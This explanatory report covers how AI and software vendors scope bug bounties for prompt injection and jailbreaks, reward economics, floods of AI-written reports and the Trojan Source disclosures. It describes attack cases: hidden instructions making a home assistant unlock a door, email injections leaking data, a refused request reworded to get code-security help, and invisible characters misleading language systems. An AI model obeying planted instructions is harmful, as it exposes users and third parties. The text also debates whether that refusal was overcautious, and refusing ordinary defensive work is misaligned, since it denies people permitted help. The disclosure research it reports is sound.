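Eight of the proactive vendors, including OpenAI, GitHub and Dropbox, used what Piao and colleagues call a back channel. They excluded AI issues from their formal programs and asked researchers to report them elsewhere, such as through a web form, a button inside the product or a safety team's mailbox. They offered no rewards for these reports.

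A back channel resembles direct engagement in that the report bypasses the bounty platform and may reach the people who train the model. But the report goes to a mailbox, and the researcher doesn't know who reads it. Piao and colleagues don't know either, and suggest that future studies find out which department receives the mail. Direct engagement requires contact in both directions, so that an engineer can ask how the attack works and the researcher can test the repair. The study describes no such contact at any of these eight vendors. A researcher may get little back, as when Barton-Cooper received an automated reply from xAI.

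Whether the vendor pays matters less to this distinction, since a vendor could work closely with an unpaid academic or pay a stranger through a platform without ever speaking to them.

### Why vendors exclude AI flaws

In the policies Piao and colleagues examined, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the supposed attack was expected behavior, five said it could not be reproduced reliably, and two said they could not patch it. Another four accepted the risk as low, including GitHub, which called this "a security/usability trade-off".

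#### Expected behavior

The travel company Skyscanner describes some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". The argument for this is reasonable. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting the grammar of abusive text, and a chatbot that writes an insult on request is arguably working too. Companies would receive more reports than they could handle if every unwelcome sentence counted as a security flaw.

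Engineers and users expect different things from a language model. An engineer may well expect it to follow instructions it finds in a calendar invitation, because models are known to do that. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives an example that Google would reward, a hidden instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door. Even if engineers expect this behavior, it exposes the homeowner to burglary. "Expected behavior" is a good reason to exclude a report when the user got what they asked for and nobody else was harmed, but not when the model obeyed somebody other than its user.

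Jailbreaks are harder to settle this way because the user does get what they asked for. In 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly because of a jailbreak. According to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, testers asked Fable 5 for a security review of code with known vulnerabilities, and it refused. When they asked it to fix the code instead, it did so and, after a few more steps, wrote scripts to test the repairs. Moussouris, who says she is the only outside expert to have read the report behind the ban, said this was not a jailbreak, because finding, fixing and testing vulnerabilities is ordinary defensive work.

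Her argument depends on what the model should refuse. The testers got past a refusal by rewording their request, so in a narrow sense they defeated a safeguard. But if the safeguard was wrong to block the review, they gained only what a defender should be allowed to have. A triager could accept both points by recording that the safeguard failed and rating the failure as minor.

Anthropic has since published a draft framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, noting that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe that severity. SecurityBrief UK reports that a technique counts as severe only if it offers more than is already widely available, or greatly reduces the skill, time or resources needed for a harmful task. In Anthropic's example, help finding a certain software flaw would have been a major gain for an attacker before the flaw was disclosed, but it adds nothing now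 because scanners and existing models can already find the flaw.

This is a sensible way to avoid panic over harmless output, but it makes severity depend on what other tools can do. A jailbreak that is severe in January could be minor by June without any change to the model. The vendor also has to judge what attackers can get elsewhere, which gives it more discretion than a rule about leaked data would.

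#### No security impact

Asana, which makes project-management software, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact". Requiring evidence of impact weeds out false reports based on a chatbot's invented output. A chatbot may claim to have run a command on the vendor's server and print convincing but made-up results, so a transcript of a model saying it has been hacked is weak evidence that it was. Microsoft listed reports of this kind among the submissions that typically earn nothing, along with injections whose results only the attacker sees.

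Google has applied a similar test to jailbreaks, arguing that they affect only the user's own session. That argument holds when a jailbreak produces a rude poem, but not when it produces instructions that help the user make a biological weapon, because the victims would be people outside the session. OpenAI and Anthropic now pay for some jailbreaks of this kind, so they evidently take harm beyond the session into account.

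The test also fits poorly when the user is the victim. Dangerous advice to a distressed person stays within one conversation and involves no attacker, so a program that asks which other person's account was affected would miss it.

#### No direct fix

OpenAI used to argue that model safety issues were unsuitable for bounties because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly." This argument has some merit, since a bounty normally pays for information that lets an engineer fix a flaw, and the engineer may learn nothing new from the tenth jailbreak of the same type.

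Piao and colleagues took their title from Google's remark that abuse risks are often inherent to product features, and they cite it as a reason for declaring content safety out of scope. But in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google made the remark to explain why it should often leave an abused feature running and add protections against exploitation at scale. The same rules accept reports of any abuse risk in services that Google's main bounty covers. Google excluded jailbreaks elsewhere, but here it was willing to pay for reports of inherent risks.

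Vendors' behavior also counts against this reason. A universal jailbreak is no more a standalone bug than an ordinary jailbreak is, and patching one doesn't rule out the next, but companies still pay for universal jailbreaks when the possible harm is bad enough. They are paying partly to measure how well their safeguards work, which is useful even if no complete fix exists. The lack of a direct fix may justify paying for fewer examples of an attack, but it doesn't justify having no channel for reporting new attacks.

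### Reproducibility and the 50% rule

Meta excludes issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced". The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March accepts attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent only if they work at least 50% of the time.

Take again an attack that works in 8% of attempts, such as an injection hidden in an email that makes an assistant leak private data. It falls far short of the threshold. If the attempts are independent, though, it will probably succeed at least once before long:

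- In 10 attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.92^10, or about 57%.
- In 50 attempts, it is 1 − 0.92^50, or about 98%.

An attacker can send fifty emails for almost nothing and may need only one leak. The rule would exclude this attack even though an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly succeed.

Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes. A filter that blocks a message once will probably block an identical one again, and fifty strange emails may attract attention. The attacker can vary the wording, but 98% is still better treated as a rough upper estimate for a careless target than as a forecast.

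The rule does save work. A triager who wants a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once needs 5 attempts if it works half the time and 36 if it works 8% of the time. That difference is large for a team with hundreds of reports to check, some of them invented by a chatbot.

The 50% threshold is imprecise, however, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many attempts the triager should make. If the triager makes ten attempts and requires five successes, an attack that works half the time would still fail the test about 38% of the time by chance. Two researchers with equally reliable attacks could easily get different results.

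The rule also combines whether a flaw exists with how dangerous it is, two questions that a triager could keep separate. An assistant does not send a stranger's files to an outside server by chance, so a single success with good logs is strong evidence that the flaw exists. This is less true of harmful text, which a model may occasionally produce without any attack, so the triager needs to compare the rate with and without the technique. The success rate is also relevant to how dangerous the flaw is, alongside the cost of each attempt and the damage done by one success. For example, an 8% chance of leaking a company's mailbox seems worse than a 60% chance of changing the tone of a summary.

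Microsoft's AI bounty required reproducible steps but set no minimum for how often they had to work. Microsoft also asked for the conversation ID, which the researcher could get by typing a command into Copilot. The ID presumably let Microsoft's staff look up the original session, which would help when a second attempt produced a different result.

### Current rules and rewards

Several major vendors have changed their programs since August 2025, when the Edinburgh study's record of policies ends.

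Google opened its dedicated AI program that October. When it first extended its bounty to AI in 2023, its criteria listed prompt injections as in scope if the victim could not see them and they changed the victim's account or assets (Google, 2023). The new program excludes prompt injections by name, but Google still pays for attacks like the one on the door lock. A survey that counts attacks by name could therefore record a switch from "in scope" to "out of scope" even though such attacks still qualify.

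*Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025) reports that bonuses can raise Google's maximum reward from $20,000 to $30,000, and lists smaller rewards for flaws in categories such as model theft and help with phishing. SecurityWeek reports that researchers had earned more than $430,000 for flaws in Google's AI products by the time the program opened. Evidently, researchers can still find flaws to report when jailbreaks are excluded.

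OpenAI has changed more. Piao and colleagues placed it in the back-channel group, but its Safety Bug Bounty now pays for some problems that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. These include hijacked agents, agents that take other harmful actions, and leaks of proprietary information about a model's reasoning. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the maximum reward as $7,500. Jailbreaks remain outside the public program. OpenAI may make exceptions for other flaws that lead directly to user harm but, in line with its earlier objection about fixes, it requires the researcher to identify "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

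OpenAI's safety and security teams can move reports between their two programs, which should spare researchers from guessing where to submit. But the teams' choice can also affect how much a researcher is paid. The security program's base reward for a critical flaw, which rose in November 2026 according to Help Net Security, is up to four times the safety program's maximum. A data leak caused by an injection could plausibly belong to either program.

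OpenAI runs a private program for the most dangerous jailbreaks. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. To qualify, the technique must defeat an entire preset biosafety challenge. Researchers must apply, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. The reward is higher than OpenAI's base reward for a critical security flaw but lower than what it offers for an exceptional one. Piao and colleagues had similarly found that nine vendors in their sample paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of the same severity, but none paid more than its top conventional reward.

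Anthropic also separates reports by type. Its public bounty on HackerOne covers conventional security flaws, while under its policy, reports of jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations go to an email address. Anthropic (2026) closed a parallel unpaid disclosure program in May and redirected researchers to the paid one.

Anthropic has a separate program for universal jailbreaks. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for new ones in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons, and gave participants access to unreleased safeguards. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a similar program in 2025, which tested a newer version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop such jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now also covers deployed systems. A jailbreak that works for only one question doesn't qualify. In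 2026 Anthropic added a HackerOne channel for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks.

Microsoft's AI bounty is the hardest to bring up to date. Piao and colleagues recorded more AI-related changes at Microsoft than at any other vendor. As of November 2024, the bounty covered Copilot on the web, in apps and in Windows, along with Bing's generative search. Rewards depended on the flaw's severity and the report's quality. A critical flaw earned $30,000 with a high-quality report and $12,000 with a poor one. A less severe "Important" flaw also earned $12,000 if the report was excellent. Microsoft could decline to pay for a pattern of attack if it was already investigating a broad defense. This kept it from paying for many variants of the same attack, but researchers had no obvious way to know in advance which patterns it was investigating.

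| Program and date of terms | Main AI flaws accepted | Treatment of jailbreaks | Highest stated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI program, October 2025 | Changes to a victim's data; leaks; model theft | Excluded | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents; leaks; other harmful agent actions | Excluded | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks of biology safeguards | Accepted from approved applicants | $50,000 |
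| Microsoft AI bounty, November 2024 | Manipulation of a model or its answers; disclosure of information | Excluded if only the attacker is affected | $30,000 |
| Anthropic jailbreak bounty, 2024 round | Universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas | Accepted if new and universal | $15,000 |

Vendors agree fairly well about leaks and unauthorized actions. An injection that reliably steals another user's email would have a good chance of qualifying as a vulnerability at Google, OpenAI or Microsoft, though each describes it differently. If it worked only 8% of the time, it would fail OpenAI's safety rule but could still meet Microsoft's, provided Microsoft's staff could reproduce it.

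Companies agree much less about jailbreaks than about data leaks. A technique that gets a model to answer dangerous biology questions could earn $50,000 from OpenAI if the finder had joined its private program, but nothing from Google's AI bounty. Some of this variation is reasonable, since companies sell different products and face different risks. But it means researchers can't tell from the behavior alone whether a finding is valid, so the case for common definitions is stronger for jailbreaks than for data leaks.

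Google's *Expanding Transparency* announces that the company will automatically publish reports submitted to its main bounty from December 1, 2026, if they earn at least $10,000 and Google has fixed the flaw. Researchers may learn more from these reports about how Google applies its rules, but the announcement does not mention the AI program. Even if Google includes that program, it will publish only reports it accepted, and the disputes over expected behavior are mostly about reports that vendors reject.

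## Whether rewards bring better reports or more reports

Once a vendor has decided which flaws to accept, it has to decide what to pay for them. A higher reward may persuade skilled researchers to look harder, or it may persuade more people to submit speculative reports, which AI tools have made much easier to produce.

### An illustrative model

A researcher who suspects a flaw has to decide whether to write it up. Suppose the vendor accepts the report with probability *p* and pays a reward *R*, and the report takes time and tools worth *c*. On average, filing makes money when *pR* is greater than *c* and breaks even when *p* = *c*/*R*.

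If a reward is $1,000 and a report takes $200 worth of work, a researcher breaks even when the report has a 20% chance of earning the reward (all the figures in this model are illustrative). A researcher who thinks the chance is 10% won't write the report. If a language model can write it for $2, the break-even chance falls to 0.2%, so a researcher could file reports that the vendor rejects 499 times out of 500 without losing money.

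Reviewing reports takes the vendor's time, which the researcher has no reason to consider. If a review takes *h* hours and a share *v* of reports is valid, the vendor spends *h*/*v* hours for each valid report. At two hours a review, that is 10 hours when 20% of reports are valid and 1,000 hours when 0.2% are. Most reports would be more likely to be valid than the break-even report, so 1,000 hours is a worst case.

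Raising the reward from $1,000 to $3,000 has two effects in this model. The break-even chance for a report that costs $200 falls from 20% to about 7%, so the vendor receives weaker reports. But a search that takes $2,000 of work and nearly always succeeds also becomes profitable. Which effect is larger depends on how many people can do the difficult work and how many are guessing, so settling the question requires data.

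### Google's reward increase of July 2024

The best data come from just before AI-written reports became common. In July 2024 Google raised its main bounty program's rewards, which had hardly changed since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in its most sensitive products went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studies the results using Google's internal records. All six authors list Google Research as an affiliation.

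They counted 957 distinct bugs that 487 researchers reported from January 2023 to December 2024 and that Google's reviewers accepted as vulnerabilities. For comparison, they used two Google programs whose rewards had stayed about the same since 2022, one for abuse risks and one for open-source software, with 367 bugs between them. They left out bugs from grants and in-person events, which Google often aims at its best researchers.

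After the reward increase, accepted bugs averaged 12.94 more a month, a rise of about 37% that is unlikely to be chance. But bug counts might have been rising anyway, so Wang and colleagues also used regression discontinuity, fitting a trend on each side of July 2024 and measuring the jump between them. The estimated jump was about 10 bugs a month (95% confidence interval −8 to 28). Because the interval includes zero, the test doesn't establish that the higher rewards caused the rise in the total.

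The results for the best reports are stronger. Google's reviewers mark reports of exceptional quality as high-merit. Bugs from these reports rose from 1.50 to 4.67 a month, which gave Google 28 in six months instead of the nine expected at the old rate. The estimated jump in July was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). For bugs in the most sensitive products, the jump of 2.34 a month was significant (p = 0.028). Neither comparison program had a similar surge.

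Wang and colleagues also calculated the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment per bug. An elasticity of 1 means the number of bugs rises in proportion to pay. The number of high-merit bugs rose by 211% while the average payment for them rose by 157%, so their elasticity is 211/157, or 1.34.

| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in bugs | Rise in average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
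|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted bugs | 35.38 | 48.33 | 37% | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.88 | 15.33 | 55% | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.50 | 4.67 | 211% | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

The interval for high-merit bugs is very wide. Doubling the average payment would bring 36% more of them if the true elasticity is 0.36, and more than six times as many if it is 5.39. The average payment is an imperfect measure of how much Google raised its rewards, because it also depends on which bugs researchers report. In the comparison programs, it rose by 76% even though the published rewards had barely changed.

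Based on these averages, each additional bug cost Google roughly $11,500, since its monthly spending in the program rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000. The figure is high because Google also paid more for bugs that people would have reported at the old price. It could still be a bargain if one of the additional bugs would have let an attacker take over Google accounts.

The number of new researchers joining each month stayed about the same, which is surprising if people respond to money as the model assumes. But a few of those who joined after July were unusually productive, and existing researchers found more of the serious bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across bugs incidentally and will report them for any reasonable payment, while a few professionals choose targets based on the reward. If so, higher rewards mostly affect the professionals, whom vendors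 most want to attract.

One check by Wang and colleagues strengthens the case that rewards improve the quality of reports more than their number. Google Cloud got its own bounty program in October 2024, and the announcement could have attracted reports by itself. When they removed all Cloud bugs, the rise in the total disappeared, but the rises in high-merit bugs and in bugs in the most sensitive products remained. Those gains may not last, since both kinds seemed to taper off later in 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the easiest bugs to find.

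The study counts only accepted bugs, so it can't show how much triage work Google did to get the better ones. A reward that brought ten false reports with each real one would look the same as a reward that brought no false reports. The study also covers conventional software, and its main results end in December 2024. Wang and colleagues stopped there partly because AI tools were about to change how people hunt for bugs.

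### AI-written reports at curl

curl is a free tool for transferring data that runs inside phones, cars, televisions and much else. The project started paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019, using HackerOne to receive them and an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, to pay for most of them. Of the first 477 reports, 15.4% were real vulnerabilities, another 19.4% were ordinary bugs, and nearly all the rest were neither. The founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, says the share of real vulnerabilities fell below 5% in 2025. He blames AI-written reports that described flaws that did not exist, along with worse reports from people. The bounty ended on January 31, 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities.

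Bad reports had always been common at curl, but the security team could usually dismiss them in a few minutes. A long, plausible report takes much more work to disprove. Stenberg wrote in 2025 that each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some members of the team have about three hours a week for curl. If about 15% of reports are valid, as in the past, the team spends 10 to 80 hours on reports for each real vulnerability. At 5%, it spends 30 to 240 hours.

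HackerOne lowers a researcher's reputation score for a rejected report, but Stenberg found this useless against newcomers, who can open another account the following week. He also thought that many of them sincerely believed an AI tool had found a flaw. The model assumes that researchers know their chances, but someone who is sure they are right may file a report even without a reward. Stenberg therefore warned that the flood of reports might continue after the bounty ended.

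Later events partly support him. curl first moved its reports to GitHub, and Stenberg told Computer Weekly that leaving HackerOne had an "immense impact" on the number of reports. In March 2026 the project returned to HackerOne, still without paying. By April, the false AI reports were no longer a problem, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos*. The share of real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%, but reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and nearly all of them showed signs of AI use.

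Removing the money may not be what removed curl's bad reports, because curl also changed its platform twice in the same few months and AI tools improved. According to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026), several bounty platforms date the surge in AI-assisted reports to February 2026, when more capable models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came out. In what Stenberg describes as an informal poll, maintainers of more than 20 other open-source projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him that they saw the same trend, which suggests that better tools explain much of the improvement.

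The bounty alone doesn't explain curl's bad year, either, although the flood of false reports might not have happened without it. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found their report volumes had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg suspects the reward was a big part of curl's problem but doesn't know why his project suffered more than the others.

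Better reports have not reduced the curl team's workload. Stenberg's *The pressure* put the rate by May at more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. If about 15% of those were real, the team had to confirm, fix and announce roughly one vulnerability a week. That is in line with Stenberg's guess in April that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced 22 fixes for a single release in October. From October 26, the project also wanted researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity in public and keep only the serious ones private.

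The volunteer project curl received more valid reports than ever without offering a reward, which weakens the argument that vendors must pay to get reports, at least for software that widely used. Stenberg still thinks that money attracts experts who could spend their time elsewhere. In the bounty's first five and a half years, 27 people earned all of the rewards, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, received 25 of the 69 payments. A project that loses someone like him might not notice for a while, especially when AI tools are finding plenty of other bugs to fix.

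### The flood at larger companies

Large vendors and platforms saw similar growth. In *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026), Tony Lee, who runs HackerOne's triage operation, reports that the company received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, and 22% more than in the previous quarter. According to Ng, submissions to Immunefi, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, rose by 136% in the first nine months of the year. This similar growth on unrelated platforms probably comes more from researchers using the same tools than from any one program's rewards.

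Report quality collapsed at curl but not, on average, among HackerOne's customers. In the spring of 2026 HackerOne, which sells the service being measured, said that submissions had grown by 76% in a year while the share of findings it confirmed as exploitable had stayed at about 25%. The number of real vulnerabilities would then have grown about as fast as the number of reports. The share rated high or critical rose to 32%, from a usual 26% to 28%. In the autumn update, Lee says that the ratio of useful reports to noise is improving but doesn't give the ratio.

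Google had less success and has temporarily closed its open-source bounty to product flaws. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, writes that the company had warned in March of a surge of AI-generated reports, some describing invented bugs and others trivial ones. Wang and colleagues used this program as one of their two comparisons because its rewards hadn't changed, so a change in rewards, at least through 2024, doesn't explain the surge. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, also stopped taking new reports because of AI-assisted research, according to SecurityWeek.

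Apple responded by limiting how many reports a researcher can have open at once. Anyone who reaches the limit must wait 30 days or ask for a higher one. Sims, in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, relays a Financial Times account of how this affected Bynario, a seven-person security team. Bynario reported eight exploits to Apple in 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks, and the limit initially blocked it when it tried to report five of them. One allowed an attacker with ordinary screen-sharing access to take full control of a Mac, and might have sold for up to $200,000 on the black market. Apple has since contacted the team.

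Bynario is only one case, and the delay may have been short. But the case shows a problem with treating volume as a sign of low quality. A careless beginner and an expert team can now both produce fifty reports in a month, and a limit on reports applies equally to both.

### Whom each remedy excludes

A vendor could pay less. In Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*, Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, argues that bounties should fall because they compensated people for time and skill that AI tools have made less necessary. Moussouris says in the same article that any payment may be enough to attract cheap AI labor. The model's results support Moussouris's view. If a report costs $2, cutting the reward from $1,000 to $100 raises the break-even chance only from 0.2% to 2%. To get it back to 20%, the vendor would have to cut the reward to $10, which no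 professional would work for.

Google has cut some of its rewards for Chrome and Android flaws. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes the company as saying it expects its total payments to rise in 2026, so it evidently plans to pay for more bugs at lower prices.

#### Track records

GitHub (2026) announced that from July 27 it would pay lower rewards in its public program and much higher ones to trusted researchers in a permanent, invitation-only program. It also promised those researchers faster answers and closer work with its engineers.

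| Severity | Public program | Invited program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher qualifies for the invited program with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings. Someone who gets in with two high-severity findings earns $10,000 for them at public prices, while an invited researcher would have earned $40,000 for the same two. Someone who plans to stay in the program may accept earning $30,000 less at first, but the lower public price gives a researcher who has found one or two serious bugs less reason to report them.

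The lower prices probably do little to stop careless reports, since even a $250 reward is worth a try at $2 a report. GitHub also limits how many reports researchers can send until their HackerOne record reaches a set standard, and newcomers get up to four. Newcomers have reason to save those four for good findings, so the limit should discourage guessing much more than the price does. Node.js's *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) describes a stricter rule. From February, researchers without a sufficient record could no longer report to that project through HackerOne and had to contact its security staff on Slack, which is awkward for newcomers but still lets them report.

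#### Caps and identity checks

A cap on reports, like Apple's, mostly affects productive researchers. It works best if they can tell which of their findings matter most and send those first. A cap fails if researchers can open a second account, and so does a reputation score, as Stenberg found. HackerOne now requires researchers to verify their identity before submitting to a bounty program, which makes both controls harder to evade.

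Identity checks exclude people who have good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee who finds a flaw in a business partner's product or a researcher in a country where testing is legally risky. HackerOne still lets unverified researchers report flaws to vendors that have an unpaid disclosure program on its platform. That seems a fair compromise, because careless reporters have little to gain without payment.

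#### Deposits

In the model, charging for reports addresses the problem directly. If a researcher pays a nonrefundable fee *f*, the break-even chance rises to (*c* + *f*)/*R*. With a $1,000 reward and a report that costs $2, a fee of $198 restores the old threshold of 20%. The developers of Firedancer, software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, started charging such a fee in October 2026. According to Ng, anyone who wants a bounty must destroy one unit of the currency with each report, and loses it even if the report is a duplicate.

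A deposit that the vendor returns for valid reports would be fairer to good researchers. It would have to be about $248 to produce the same 20% threshold, but a researcher with a 90% chance of acceptance would lose only about $25 of it on average, compared with $198 under the fee.

Either version still excludes people who can't spare the money. A careful researcher may also pay to submit a correct report and get nothing because someone else ran the same tool first. Lee says such duplicates are especially common in open-source software, because many researchers run AI scanners on the same code. Stenberg rejected a fee for curl partly because it would keep out some people with real findings and partly because handling payments from many countries would be more work for the project.

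#### Automated triage

Using AI to sort reports is attractive because it excludes nobody in advance. Lee says HackerOne's AI agents now process close to half of all reports, closing obvious spam, duplicates and other clear cases at least as accurately as human analysts making the same kinds of decision. If a researcher comments on a closed report, a person looks at it again. HackenProof, another cryptocurrency platform, told Ng it handles 70% of submissions without a human.

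Researchers whose valid reports resemble invalid ones are most at risk of having them wrongly closed. Thacker says human managers wrongly close prompt injection bugs as duplicates, and an automated system could do the same faster. HackerOne's accuracy figures are self-reported and concern the easier decisions. The right to a second look helps if researchers know they have it and don't give up.

Automated triage does not fix the flaws, either. HackerOne (2026) reports that its customers' backlog of valid, unresolved findings grew 131% despite faster repairs. Even a perfect filter would give a vendor in that position more good reports than its engineers could act on. A higher reward would make the backlog longer, though it might still be worthwhile if it replaced minor findings with serious ones, as Google's increase seems to have done.

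### What is known about reports of AI flaws

Very little of this evidence concerns flaws in AI systems. curl is conventional software, the platforms mostly receive reports on conventional software, and Google's AI products were not yet a significant part of Wang and colleagues' 2024 data. Nobody has published a comparable study of what happens when a vendor raises the reward for reporting a prompt injection or a jailbreak.

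HackerOne received more reports of AI flaws in 2025, but its figures don't show whether rewards were the reason. HackerOne says that 1,121 customer programs included AI in their scope that year, up 270%, and that valid reports of prompt injection rose by 540%. Computer Weekly puts the rise in valid reports of all AI vulnerabilities at 210%. If all three figures cover the same period, valid reports per program rose by about 70% for prompt injection but fell by about 16% for AI vulnerabilities overall. Much of the growth probably came from companies opening more AI products to testing. HackerOne's figures also leave out rejected AI reports, so they don't show whether quality improved.

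Evidence from Google suggests that widening a bounty's scope can attract good reports. In 2025 Google added AI products to its bounty for abuse risks, one of the programs that Wang and colleagues had used for comparison. High-merit bugs in the comparison programs then increased, mostly in the AI products. New products often have many undiscovered flaws, so the increase could be due more to easy targets than to the reward. Still, it fits Google's earlier experience that AI reports led to product changes about as often as other reports.

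The incentives may be worse for AI flaws than for software bugs. A researcher can reword a jailbreak with almost no effort, and each version might earn a reward if the vendor doesn't recognize it as a duplicate. Review also takes longer when a flaw appears only some of the time. In the model, *c* is lower and *h* is higher, which both make a flood of reports more likely.

One advantage of AI flaws is that a vendor can sometimes automate the whole test. A program can send the same attack to a model a hundred times and count the successes, which a human triager would rarely have time to do. This works well for data leaks, because the program can check whether a planted secret reached an outside server. It works less well for harmful text, because a person still has to decide whether the answer would help an attacker. OpenAI's biology bounty avoids some of that work by giving every participant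 the same preset challenge.

Stricter rules against junk reports can also exclude careful AI research. In May 2026, GitHub began requiring a working demonstration of harm and offering merchandise instead of cash for low-risk findings that lead to a fix. In the same announcement, it said users are mainly responsible for prompt injection through content they choose to give an AI tool. GitHub could therefore close a thoroughly documented report of such an attack for reasons unrelated to the report's quality.

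OpenAI doubled its reward for universal biology jailbreaks in July, which created an opportunity to study whether higher rewards bring better reports or more reports. A useful comparison would count total submissions, valid submissions and hours of review before and after the change. But the result would apply mainly to vetted researchers, since the people most likely to send careless reports never get into that program.

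## What direct contact between researchers and vendors has changed

OpenAI vets the researchers in its biology bounty, so it can give them more attention than it gives strangers who write to a public queue. Most of the evidence on whether such attention gets flaws fixed consists of individual cases told by the researchers, so the effect is hard to tell. Two researchers reported a single flaw to many vendors at once, which comes closer to a fair comparison.

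### One flaw and nineteen suppliers

In 2021 Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, security researchers at the University of Cambridge, found a way to hide malicious code from the people who review it. Unicode, the standard for representing text on computers, includes invisible characters that switch the direction of text for languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. An attacker who puts them in a program can make it look harmless on screen while the computer runs something else. Their paper *Trojan Source* shows that the trick worked in 12 programming languages and on the code-hosting sites GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket.

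Boucher and Anderson sent the first reports on July 25, 2021, and gave suppliers 99 days before publication. All nineteen suppliers confirmed receipt, but some quickly dismissed the report or cited legal policies in reply. Suppliers tended to close a report immediately when it didn't resemble a familiar kind of flaw that was easy to demonstrate. The researchers got further when they named specific products at risk.

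On September 9 the researchers took the case to CERT/CC, which accepted it the same day. CERT/CC brought in three more vendors and set up a private discussion board for everyone involved, which twelve vendors joined. The flaw received its CVE identifiers only on October 18, two weeks before the deadline. According to *Trojan Source*, a CVE makes a vendor more likely to read a report carefully, but the affected vendor normally requests it, so the researchers had no identifier when they most needed one. They got theirs from MITRE, the issuer of last resort.

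Nine of the nineteen suppliers promised a patch. Eleven had bounty programs, and five of those paid the researchers an average of $2,246, or about $11,200 in total, for a flaw that affected a dozen programming languages.

Seven suppliers received reports through an outsourced platform, and the other twelve through their own web forms or email. *Talking Trojan* (2022), the follow-up paper, treats the disclosure as a natural experiment and compares firms that managed their own response with firms that outsourced it. *Trojan Source* doesn't report how many of the nine promised patches came from each group, but the small totals limit what such a comparison could show. If only one of the seven outsourcing suppliers had promised a patch, against eight of the other twelve, Fisher's exact test, a method suited to small samples, would give a 5.7% chance of a gap at least that unlikely if the channel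 made no difference. With a split of two of seven against seven of twelve, the figure would be 35%.

The comparison also covers who handles incoming reports, which is only part of direct engagement. A supplier's own web form removes one handover, but the employee who reads the report may have no more authority over the product than a platform's triager. *Talking Trojan* (2022), a post announcing the follow-up paper on the Cambridge group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, raises the separate concern that the incentives of commercial bounty programs conflict with those of platforms that coordinate many vendors.

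Working with suppliers gave Boucher and Anderson information they could not easily have obtained alone about whether anyone had already used the attack. GitHub ran their search pattern over more than a billion public commits (saved changes to code) from January to mid-October 2021 and found 7,444 matches. They judged 98.8% to be false positives. The rest used similar techniques, though not always maliciously. Contributors to the Rust programming language searched every package ever submitted to its public library and found no attacks.

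This cooperation helped show how urgent the problem was. One drawback, which the GitHub search revealed, was that two recipients of the confidential report had been experimenting with the attack in public before the embargo ended.

The responses varied with what each team thought it was responsible for. GitHub added a warning banner, and the Rust project made its compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run, reject the suspicious characters. Boucher and Anderson also reached the right people on the Java team, but the team disagreed with them, decided that code editors should handle the problem, and left the language unchanged.

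### The same trick on language systems

In the related paper *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Anderson and two colleagues used similar invisible characters to mislead software that processes human language. They reported this to four suppliers of large language-processing systems. By the time Boucher and Anderson gave a talk on both disclosures in 2022, only Google had acted, according to Light Blue Touchpaper. They later heard that Microsoft was working on a fix. This is probably the episode Piao and colleagues cite as an example of vendors ignoring a serious finding.

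The researchers' reputation can't easily explain why the toolmakers responded better, since largely the same people contacted both sets of suppliers. The blog suggests that data scientists may have a different culture from programmers, that large models are slower and more expensive to change, and that the press takes less interest in attacks on them. If expensive retraining was the main obstacle, a good relationship with the model team would not have removed it.

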